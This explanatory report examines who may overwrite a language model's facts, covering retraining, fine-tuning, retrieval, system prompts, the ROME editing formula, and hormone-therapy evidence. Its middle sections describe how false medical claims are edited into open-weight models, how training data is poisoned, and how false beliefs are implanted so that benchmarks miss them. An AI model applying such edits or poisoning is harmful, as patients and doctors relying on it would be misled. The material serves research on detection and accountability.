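# Who decides when an AI model's factual knowledge should be overwritten

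## What an AI model knows and how it can be changed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People ask these chatbots who holds an office, how much of a medicine to take, or whether a treatment works. The answers come partly from what the model learned in training and partly from what the company running it has added since, and both can be changed. An *overwrite* is any change, by any method, that makes a model give a different factual answer from before. The model's developer, a business that builds a product on the model, or a stranger who downloads a copy can make an overwrite, and governments and courts can demand one. The same techniques can correct a mistake or introduce one, so it matters who gets to use them and on what grounds.

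### How facts get into a model, and why they go stale

A model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that turn a piece of text into a prediction of the next word. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights a little after each batch of predictions so that the real next word becomes more likely. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them. For example, a model trained on many sentences containing "Pope Francis" predicts them better once its weights link the office to the man, and that link is all it means for a model to "know" who the pope is. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked this process during training, found that a model keeps gaining and losing facts until training ends.

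A model's weights stay the same after training stops. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the knowledge in them as static, while the world continues to change. The date when the training text ends is the model's *knowledge cutoff*.

Researchers disagree about where in the weights a given fact is stored. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work that places factual associations in particular layers of the network, while *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the idea of localized storage controversial. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a model used different sets of weights when it applied the same fact to different tasks. If they are right, a model is unlike a database with one entry per fact, and changing its answer to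 one question may leave the old answer in place for another question about the same fact.

The change of pope in 2025 shows how an AI model's knowledge can become outdated. Pope Francis died in April, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers and found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in a fifth of them. RNZ (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope after Leo had replaced him. For the National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* (2025), a reporter asked again on 31 October. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek denied that Leo XIV existed, while Gemini and Perplexity named him at once. The Irish Times' *My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me* (2026) describes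 a similar argument with ChatGPT in February 2026.

The National Catholic Register article about the 31 October queries told paying ChatGPT users that GPT-5 had information about the new pope because OpenAI launched it in August 2025. This reasoning confuses a model's release date with its knowledge cutoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, five months after the conclave, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) gives January 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge. Anthropic was still issuing new instructions for that model in November 2026.

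### Five ways to change an answer

**Retraining** means large-scale training on more recent text, usually to produce a new model. Only the developer can do it, since it takes the training data and a data centre full of chips. Developers rarely publish the cost, but it is at least tens of millions of dollars for a leading model, so nobody retrains just to update who is pope. The new model learns about Leo along with other recent events. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include thirteen months of text about Leo. The change lasts as long as the new model stays in use and doesn't affect older models still in service. Outsiders can see the new model's name and cutoff date, but they have to question the model to find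 out which answers changed.

Newer training text does not always override older text. The American eating disorders charity NEDA gave its helpline staff notice in March 2023 (WAER, 2023), nearly two years before Haiku 4.5's training cutoff. Yet Anthropic instructs the model to send people to another organisation's helpline because NEDA's no longer exists. The instruction is probably necessary because so many old web pages still recommend NEDA's helpline.

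**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It is much more widely accessible, since businesses can do it through cloud providers such as Azure and Google Cloud, and anyone can do it to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are free to download. According to *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning, which can alter every weight, takes thousands of examples, and lighter variants such as LoRA take hundreds. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on about 1% of their size. Fine-tuning a small model takes hours on a rented processor.

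Training a model on new facts can work well. *PASTA* (2026) raised a model's accuracy on questions about unfamiliar news from 0.02 to as much as 0.82. But the research that *The Future of Facts* reviews found that models learn new facts slowly through training, that the training can induce hallucinations (confident inventions), and that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". A model trained on "the pope is Leo XIV" might still fail on "who is Leo XIV?" Zhou and colleagues also found that when a model learns a fact from running text, its recall of that fact comes to depend on the sentences that preceded it. Scores for facts late in a passage fell by up to 38% on one measure and 56% on another, and restoring the earlier sentences reversed most of the drop. After training on a long article about the conclave, a model might name Leo as pope if the question follows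 the article's opening paragraphs, but name Francis if the question is asked without them.

A fact taught by fine-tuning stays in place until someone trains the model again. Outsiders can't see any of this training on a closed service. On a public model-sharing site, they can read the uploader's description, but Youssef and colleagues point out that no one, including the site, verifies it.

**Knowledge editing** aims to change a few chosen facts in a model without altering the rest. In the most common approach, the editor finds the weights that contribute most to connecting a subject with an answer, then computes a small adjustment so that the model completes "the pope is" with "Leo XIV". This requires access to the weights, so only the developer can edit a closed model, while anyone can edit an open one. Free software libraries automate most of the process, and one example per fact is usually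 enough. Youssef and colleagues cite tests on a small Llama model in which MEND changed ten facts in under seven seconds, once its helper network had been trained, and MEMIT took almost 170 seconds. The edited model is no bigger or slower than before, so users have almost no way to tell that it was changed.

How cleanly an edit works is less certain. Youssef and colleagues, who want readers to take malicious editing seriously, stress the high scores: on the older model GPT-2 XL, the method ROME succeeded with 99.8% of edits, and 88.1% also held when the question was reworded. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EtCon* that methods which do well in controlled tests, where the tester supplies the correct preceding words, perform poorly when the model writes freely, and that most of them degrade other abilities. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *DynEdit* that most editing methods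 suit short facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and do much worse on long answers. Updating the name of the pope is therefore about as easy as an edit gets, and updating a treatment recommendation with its exceptions is much harder.

Fine-tuning a model can also weaken earlier edits to it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated material, in 254 configurations. On one standard test set, full fine-tuning cut the success rate of the edits by 38% on average, and lighter methods cut it by just under 30%. The models were older and fairly small, and a few setups showed no loss. Still, a developer cannot count on an edit surviving a customer's later fine-tuning.

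**Retrieval** changes a model's answers for one conversation without changing its weights. When a question comes in, the system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. The company running the product chooses the sources and the rules for searching them. A hospital could limit its assistant to its own guidelines, and users of the big chatbots can often turn on web search themselves. At the $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) that Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists for Claude Fable 5.2, adding a 2,000-token article costs 1.6 cents per question, before any search fee.

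Users cannot see how a chatbot decided whether to search the web, though they can often see which pages an answer drew on. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid and got the reply "That didn't happen." According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Perplexity also failed, but Claude and Google did not. Two days later, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reasons that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault lay in the decision about when to search. Live search is slow and expensive, so automated routing decides whether to use it for each question, and the companies do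 not disclose how.

The same gap explains much of the trouble over the pope. When the National Catholic Register's reporter told ChatGPT to look Leo up, it found him. ChatGPT could name either pope, depending on a routing rule that the user could not read.

Giving a model a document also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve methods of editing, further training and retrieval on 283 recent findings about cancer treatments. Most methods got the models to reproduce a finding, even in other words, but none meaningfully improved how well they reasoned with it or recommended a treatment. The five models were small, so larger ones may do better.

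One experimental design would make retrieval nearly the only source of facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training, so that the model never learns to link facts to names and has to answer from the documents it receives. Such a model could not keep answering "Francis" from its training, but whoever chose its documents would have even more influence over its answers.

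The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's first question. Only the company running the product can change it, and doing so is the cheapest method. At the same list prices, a business that adds a forty-token sentence naming Leo as pope would pay about $320 for every million times the model processes it, or $8 if the system keeps the text in a cache. The sentence takes effect immediately and lasts until someone removes it, but it works only in that product and doesn't change the model's weights, which still link the papacy to Francis.

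Anthropic uses the system prompt for Haiku 4.5 to supply facts such as the result of the 2024 US presidential election. The prompt doesn't mention the pope, so questions about him fall under a general instruction to give the latest information the model has, add that things may have changed, and avoid confirming or denying claims about events after January 2025. When France called snap elections in the summer of 2024, Anthropic had a model whose training had ended that April, so it had no information about the new timing. In response, the company worked on stating the cutoff date more clearly, including in the system prompt.

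A prompt can also rank one source of facts above another. Anthropic decided that, for doses of children's medicine, the product's label should take priority over what Haiku 4.5 learned in training. The prompt lets the model give a dose only from a label that it finds by search or the user supplies, never from memory.

Companies differ in how much of this they let outsiders see. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its consumer apps with their history, and Willison runs a public archive that shows each change line by line. He also got Fable 5.1 to describe rules for ending conversations, and the published text doesn't include those rules, so the record is incomplete.

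### Three acts that look alike

Overwriting a model's answer can correct an error, follow a change in the world, or replace a truth with a falsehood. These look the same from outside, because in each case the model used to give one answer and now gives another. In 2025 ChatGPT told one user that Pope Francis had resigned and was living in a Vatican monastery. That was never true, so removing it would correct an error. Changing the model's answer about who is pope from Francis to Leo follows a change in the world, since the old answer was right until April 2025. Somebody could also edit an open model to name a third man, or to go back to Francis, which would replace a truth with a falsehood.

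Editing methods work the same way whether the new answer is true or false. Researchers count an edit as successful when the model gives the answer they chose, and CounterFact, a standard test set, deliberately uses false statements as targets. Someone has to determine separately whether the new answer is true.

Medical knowledge is harder to sort into errors and outdated facts. Suppose a trial shows that a drug doctors have recommended for decades does harm. The old answer that the drug helps was always wrong, even though every competent doctor gave it, because the drug itself has not changed. But the old answer about what the guidelines recommend was correct until the guidelines changed. Where the evidence is still in dispute, the two sides will disagree about whether an overwrite corrects an error or introduces one.

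We can tell the cases apart by asking who made the change, on what evidence, by what right, and who could check or undo it. These questions are easy to answer for Leo because the election was public, a company surely has the right to keep its own product current, and anyone can check the answer.

Another passage in Haiku 4.5's prompt is a harder case. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its newest models for nearly three weeks to comply with US export controls. The prompt gives the dates, and according to it the model "knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic wrote the notice and is a party to the events. It has the right to describe its own products, and its account may be entirely accurate. Its instructions also tell the model to answer fairly and to search for newer information where possible. Only Anthropic can remove the passage, but it published the text, so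 anyone can compare it with other accounts of the same period. If Anthropic had trained the same account into the model's weights, there would be no such text to compare.

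## Editing one fact in a medical model, rightly and wrongly

Suppose a hospital runs its own copy of an open-weight model and finds that it gives a wrong answer about one drug. The hospital can't retrain the model, and it would have to add a system prompt correction to every product that uses the model. Knowledge editing looks like the right tool because it is meant to change that one answer without affecting the others. Someone who wanted the model to give a wrong answer about the drug would choose knowledge editing for the same reason.

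The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly to study how models store facts, and it edits only one fact at a time. Researchers have since extended it in many ways, but the original is still a standard test case, and most of the experiments below use it or a close variant.

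### How ROME changes a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, a vector, or list of numbers, represents each word or piece of a word. A component called attention updates these vectors by moving information between words, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) updates each vector separately.

To find out which components matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on the same sentence. In the first run, they gave it "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded all the vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which obscured the subject of the sentence. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single vector to its clean value, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

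They repeated this for every position and layer, with 1,000 factual statements, on the model GPT-2 XL. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points at that position and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name.

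ROME edits one layer, chosen in advance from the averages, instead of repeating this search for each fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it at all, part of a wider dispute over where models keep facts. The edit only has to work at the chosen layer, so it doesn't depend on settling that dispute.

We can treat the MLP as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns the subject's vector into another vector, the key $k$. Its second half, a weight matrix $W$, multiplies the key to produce a value, $v = Wk$, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. For "insulin", the value should lead the model to say that insulin treats high blood sugar. To change that answer, an editor needs a matrix that gives a different value for insulin's key and nearly the same values as before for all other keys.

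ROME finds insulin's key, $k_*$, by averaging over several short texts that end in the word. For the new value, $v_*$, it searches for a vector that makes the model likely to produce the chosen answer, with a penalty if the model's general description of the subject changes. Then it computes the new matrix in one step:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

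The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the model's current one. $C$ is a table of statistics about the model's keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and it steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. The edited matrix disturbs the existing pairs of keys and values less, as measured by squared error, than any other matrix that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, called a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

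A toy case with two-number vectors shows what happens. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Say that (1, 0) is the key for insulin, and that (1, 0) as a value means "treats high blood sugar". Say that (0, 1) is the key for glucagon, a hormone that doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar, and that (0, 1) as a value means "treats low blood sugar". Someone now edits insulin to have the value (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the new matrix is

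$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), insulin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1), glucagon | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Insulin now has glucagon's value, and glucagon's own value is unchanged because its key doesn't overlap with insulin's. The related subject's key overlaps with insulin's by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change and loses everything in its value that pointed to high blood sugar. This spillover is useful when the overlapping key comes from a reworded question about insulin, where the edit should also apply, but it does damage when the key belongs to another drug. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room to keep subjects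 apart, but the same trade-off remains.

### Nothing in the formula refers to truth

The edit in the toy case is false, because insulin lowers blood sugar, and it would be dangerous in a real model. To correct it, we start from the new matrix, keep the same key and set the target value to (1, 0). The gap is now (1, −1), and the formula returns exactly the identity matrix. The correction uses the same calculation as the false edit, with one vector changed.

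The formula uses the old weights, the statistics, the key and the new value, none of which depends on whether the new answer is right. The search for $v_*$ doesn't depend on this either, because it rewards only the probability of the answer the editor typed in.

Meng and colleagues had a good reason for using only false targets in CounterFact, their set of 21,919 records for testing ROME. A model may already be likely to give a true answer before the edit, but if it starts to give an answer that was previously improbable, the edit must be responsible.

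On 7,500 of these records, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% with reworded prompts. Facts about similar subjects mostly survived. GPT-2 XL ranked the right answer first for 78.1% of them before the edit and 75.4% after, while ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reduced this to 40.4%. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the edited model then generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation, and advised against treating language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings.

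### False medical facts

Two years later, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to medicine. The researchers prepared 1,025 false biomedical statements, including the one about insulin, and edited them into four models with six to eight billion weights, one of which, Meditron, was a medical model. Each attack changed about 1.1% of the weights. Afterwards, the false answer was far more probable than before and the true answer less probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt.

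The falsehoods also appeared in answers to other questions. After an edit about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, the model GPT-J described it in several contexts as a treatment for high blood sugar. The edited models predicted ordinary text as well as the originals did, so their general performance did not reveal the edits. GPT-4o wrote the test items, and a doctor who checked 50 of them found that 47 fully matched the intended false statement.

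Han and colleagues also wrote 1,048 false statements to match questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited them into Llama 3. The edited model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. That is a lot for an exam of this kind, but the figure includes all changed answers, whether or not they were wrong. Nearly two-thirds of the answers stayed the same even though each question had a matching false statement, so it is evidently easier to get a model to repeat a false statement than to apply it.

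In one of the paper's examples, a model lists beta-blockers as the only first-choice treatment for high blood pressure, contrary to medical guidelines. A drug company could gain from that change. In another, the model doubles the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which risks liver damage. A drug company would have no right to decide what doctors read about its product, but it could edit an open-weight model without anyone's permission. A hospital that downloaded the edited copy would find that it performed normally on everything else.

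Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested whether a harmful edit looks different from a helpful one. They measured Llama 3's general knowledge and reasoning with no edit, after an edit that added misinformation, and after one that corrected an error. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 62.4% unedited, 61.1% after a ROME edit that added a falsehood, and 59.9% after a ROME edit that corrected an error. Scores on three other tests barely moved in either case. Nobody could have told the corrected model from the corrupted one by these scores alone, though they are averages over only five edits each and the differences are small enough to be noise.

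The same experiments compared two kinds of falsehood on five small models. One kind contradicts common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and the other uses specialist terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". With ROME, Llama 3 gave the false answer 90% of the time for the first kind and 52% for the second, but two of the five models gave the specialist falsehoods slightly more often. When Chen and colleagues used another name for the subject, for example asking what "immunizations" contain, all five models gave the falsehoods about common knowledge more often. This was true for all three methods they tried, which were ROME, fine-tuning and placing the false statement in the prompt.

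### Falsehoods in the training text

Someone without access to a model's weights can still try to influence what a developer's next model learns by getting false statements into the text the developer collects. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this for medicine in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to AHRQ's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), they implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce harmful models.

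The amount was 0.001% of the training data, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann leads the team. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on the usual benchmarks did not change. The effect was modest, but the tests a hospital would probably consult before buying a model did not detect it.

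Oermann's team proposed comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. In a simulation this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The comparison works because the graph provides a standard of truth from outside the model, so it depends on whoever maintains the graph. If a treatment recommendation changes and nobody updates the graph, the check will flag correct answers as harmful.

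### Positions on the public record

A medical fact often fits in a short sentence, but many claims that people would want to manipulate come with a body of evidence. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied one such kind of claim, the documented positions of public figures. They collected 2,178 records, such as "Donald Trump opposes higher taxes on the wealthy", for 261 figures from OnTheIssues, a website that tracks what American politicians say and how they vote. They then tried to reverse each position, using eight methods on two small models.

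Each answer received a score from 0 to 2. A model got 0 if it did not state the false position, 1 if it stated the position with no evidence or with contradictory evidence, and 2 if it also gave supporting evidence. The three methods that adjust a model's internal activity without changing its weights scored far below 1. ROME and most of the fine-tuning methods scored about 1, indicating a superficial change. In one case, the edited model stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then described her work on a bill to ban assault weapons.

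These edits were weakest when the model had to reason. On multiple-choice questions, ROME got Llama 3.1 to choose the false position 94.5% of the time, but this fell to 33% when the model was asked to analyse the evidence first. The edits also lowered the model's score on the same politician's other positions from 1.73 to 0.08 out of 2.

Cao and colleagues also developed a variant that brought the evidence into line with the false position, which makes the paper's earlier results less reassuring. The variant raised ROME's score on Llama 3.1 from 0.99 to 1.64, and the edited model backed the false position with invented statements and sources. The model chose that position in 73% of the questions that asked it to analyse the evidence first, and its general reasoning scores stayed about the same.

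### How well editing works for honest purposes

The hospital that wants to correct a wrong answer also has reason to doubt that editing will work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but the six methods they tried on Llama 2 averaged 38.5%. The rates ranged from 1.2% for a method called GRACE to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning, and ROME reached 58.5%.

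Most of the gap came from how researchers scored the methods. The older tests supplied the correct preceding words, a practice Li and colleagues also criticised, and cut off the model's output at the length of the right answer, so they missed any errors that came after it. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, replied that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison on Llama 3, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% once the testers let the model finish its answer.

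The results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another. The average success rate across methods fell to about 10%, and ROME's to 0.1%, as later edits destroyed earlier ones. A hospital might therefore be able to correct one fact by this method, but it couldn't maintain a medical model that way for long.

Even one edit can disturb nearby facts. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *EditRisk-Bench* that ROME succeeded with 99.1% of edits on a version of Llama 3, but that only 41.7% of the unrelated facts they checked survived. The general tests that Han and Chen used would miss much of this damage, because they cover a wide range of material and an edit does most of its damage to facts near the edited one. In a medical model, those are likely to be facts about similar drugs.

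A successful edit may also leave a model unable to work out what follows from the new fact. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, give the example of a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister but still can't say who the prime minister's wife is. They edited Qwen3-32B with realistic changes, such as new chief executives and government officials. With ROME, the model recalled 90.3% of the new facts in the original wording and 37.7% when the wording changed. It correctly answered only 3.0% of the questions that depended on a new fact without asking for it directly.

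That last number matters most for medicine, because doctors seldom ask a model to recite a recommendation. They are more likely to describe a patient and ask what to do. A correction isn't useful if the model learns that a drug is unsafe in kidney disease but still recommends it for a patient whose kidney disease appears only in the case notes. In their tests on cancer treatments, Thede and colleagues saw the same gap between repeating a finding and using it.

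Gao and colleagues got much better results by training the model on a background story for each change and on questions that required combining the new fact with older ones. The model then answered 93.8% of the dependent questions. This method takes more work than replacing an entry because it is closer to teaching a topic.

### Are falsehoods harder to install than truths?

A false edit should be harder to make consistent than a true one, and easier to expose, because a falsehood conflicts with many other things the model has learned. The politician who supports gun rights in one sentence and an assault weapons ban in the next is an example. Such conflicts would give some protection whoever the editor was. So even if an editing tool works the same way for true and false answers, rules about who may edit a model that doctors rely on, and what evidence they must show first, may not be the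 only possible safeguard.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this question in *Believe It or Not*. They measured how deeply a model "believes" an implanted claim, that is, whether it uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally like things it learned in ordinary training. They compared three methods of implanting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 claims that ranged from plausible news to gravity following an inverse cube law.

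Direct editing with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, did poorly on every test. Telling the model the false claim in a persuasive prompt worked until somebody challenged it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later improved on simple prompting with some additional training, but the model also dropped those claims when a user pushed back over several turns. Fine-tuning the model on a large and varied set of documents that took the claim for granted often produced something much like ordinary knowledge. After this training, the model held to most of the claims when told that it had been trained on something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model.

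Plausibility made a large difference. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors to tell true from false. The classifier picked out most of the false ones. This is the strongest support for the reply, because the true claims were implanted the same way, so the classifier must have detected more than implantation itself.

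But the classifier failed on the most plausible falsehoods. It missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Someone who wanted to mislead doctors would probably choose a plausible falsehood, such as a wrong dose. That is closer to another of the implanted claims, that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, than to a new law of gravity. Qwen3-32B, another model trained on the cake claim, mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to such answers, and the method worked better on larger models, so more capable models won't necessarily be harder to mislead.

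The editing experiments give the reply even less support. Yang and colleagues applied the same realistic test to CounterFact, whose targets are all false, and to their own set of true corrections. Across three models, edits succeeded 55.7% of the time for false answers and 38.9% for true ones. When they reworded the questions, the rates were 28.3% for false answers and 35.1% for true ones. The two sets differ in other ways, including how hard the questions are, so this doesn't show that falsehoods are easier to install. But if true edits had a large advantage, the results should have shown it more clearly.

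Falsity isn't the main reason that edits stay shallow, either. Gao and colleagues used realistic changes of office, and ROME still failed on 97% of the questions that depended on them. The remedy is also much the same for true and false claims. Gao and colleagues surrounded each new fact with a story that connected it to the model's other knowledge, and Slocum and colleagues used documents that did something similar for false claims. Many of the new officials and executives in Gao and colleagues' experiment were fictional, so training the model to reason well with new facts also trained it to reason well with invented ones.

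The reply has a deeper problem in medicine, because a model can resist a new claim only when the claim conflicts with its training text, and that text is sometimes wrong. When a good trial overturns a long-standing treatment, the new finding contradicts most of that text, while a false claim that the old treatment is safer than anyone thought would contradict little of it. The model would then resist an honest editor's correction more than a dishonest editor's false claim.

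The difficulty of installing a falsehood gives some protection against crude or absurd ones and makes the rest take more work. It can't replace a rule for the people who edit models, and that rule has to require more than good intentions, since a well-meaning editor with outdated evidence can do as much harm as a malicious one. For a medical model, someone should answer for the change, be able to point to the evidence for it, and test the edited model on patient cases and similar drugs as well as on the edited sentence. They should also keep the original weights so that the hospital can undo the edit if it turns out to be wrong. Such a rule can bind the hospital or the company that supplies its model, but it can do little about a stranger who edits a downloaded copy, so a hospital also needs to know where its copy came from.

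## Hormone therapy at menopause: medical advice reversed, then revised again

Anyone who has to show evidence before editing a medical AI model must still decide which evidence counts, and that can be hard even when everyone involved is honest. American doctors widely recommended hormone therapy in the 1990s, turned sharply against it after 2002, and by late 2026 were recommending it again to many women with symptoms of menopause.

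At menopause, usually around age 50, a woman's ovaries produce much less estrogen and progesterone. Hormone therapy replaces them through pills, patches or creams. It relieves hot flashes and night sweats and slows the thinning of bones. For decades doctors also gave it to women without symptoms, hoping to prevent heart disease and other illnesses of old age. The evidence that it relieves symptoms has always been better than the evidence that it prevents disease, and much of the confusion since 2002 comes from mixing up the two uses.

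### What the trial overturned

Doctors first used hormones to delay the effects of ageing in the 1940s, according to *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). When studies in the 1970s linked estrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining, doctors added a progestin, a drug that acts like progesterone, to counter the risk. By the 1990s hormone therapy was among the most commonly prescribed medicines.

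The case for prevention rested on observational studies, which compared women who chose to take hormones with women who didn't. In the best known, the Nurses' Health Study, women taking hormones had roughly 40% less coronary heart disease. The American College of Physicians advised in 1992 that all women past menopause should consider preventive therapy. But women who took hormones also tended to be wealthier, better educated and healthier to begin with, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

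A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* describes the design of two such trials, run by the Women's Health Initiative, a US government programme. In one, 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 took either a daily pill combining estrogen and a progestin or a placebo. In the other, 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy took estrogen alone or a placebo. The investigators stopped the combined trial early in 2002, on the advice of its safety board, because of the risk of breast cancer. The National Institutes of Health stopped the estrogen-alone trial in 2004 because estrogen raised the risk of stroke and did not protect the heart.

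The table gives the main results. A hazard ratio is the rate of an illness among women on hormones divided by the rate among women on placebo, so 1.29 means the rate was 29% higher on hormones. The heart and stroke ratios for the combined pill also appear in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy*, and those for estrogen alone also appear in *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*. The absolute differences come from the investigators' 2002 report in *JAMA*.

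| Outcome | Combined pill, hazard ratio | Combined pill, cases per 10,000 women per year | Estrogen alone, hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 7 more | 0.94 |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 8 more | 1.35 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 | 8 more | 0.79 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 5 fewer | 0.67 |

About 38 in 10,000 women on the combined pill developed breast cancer each year, compared with 30 in 10,000 on placebo. The added risk is small for one woman, but it would mean many more cases if millions of healthy women took the pill for years. The heart result did even more to end preventive use, because protecting the heart had been the main reason for it. Estrogen alone, by contrast, had no clear effect on heart disease, and the women who took it had less breast cancer over 13 years of follow-up.

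The participants were 63 years old on average, and most were more than ten years past menopause and had no hot flashes. This made sense for a prevention trial, because older women have more heart attacks. It also meant the results might not apply to a 51-year-old woman who wanted relief from her symptoms.

Rossouw and colleagues pooled the two trials in 2007 and grouped the women by time since menopause. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 0.76 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.10 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.28 for those twenty or more years past it. This pattern supports the timing hypothesis, which holds that hormones do not harm the heart, and may even help it, if a woman starts them early. But the 95% confidence interval for the first group ran from 0.50 to 1.16, so the data were reasonably compatible with anything from a halving of these women's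 risk to a slight increase.

### The warnings and their removal

According to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, to the labels of hormone products in 2003. The warnings covered every hormone treatment for menopause, including low-dose vaginal creams, which the trials had not tested and which put very little estrogen into the blood. They also mentioned dementia, because of a companion study of women aged 65 and over.

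On 10 November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would start removing most of these warnings. The department argued that the trial's participants were too old to represent women at menopause, that they took a formulation no longer in common use, and that the increase in breast cancer was not statistically significant. *FDA moves to lift ‘black box’ warnings from hormone therapies* (Carnahan, 2025) reports that Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, added that trials did not support fears of more deaths from breast cancer. Estrogen-only systemic products, which reach the whole body, keep the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining.

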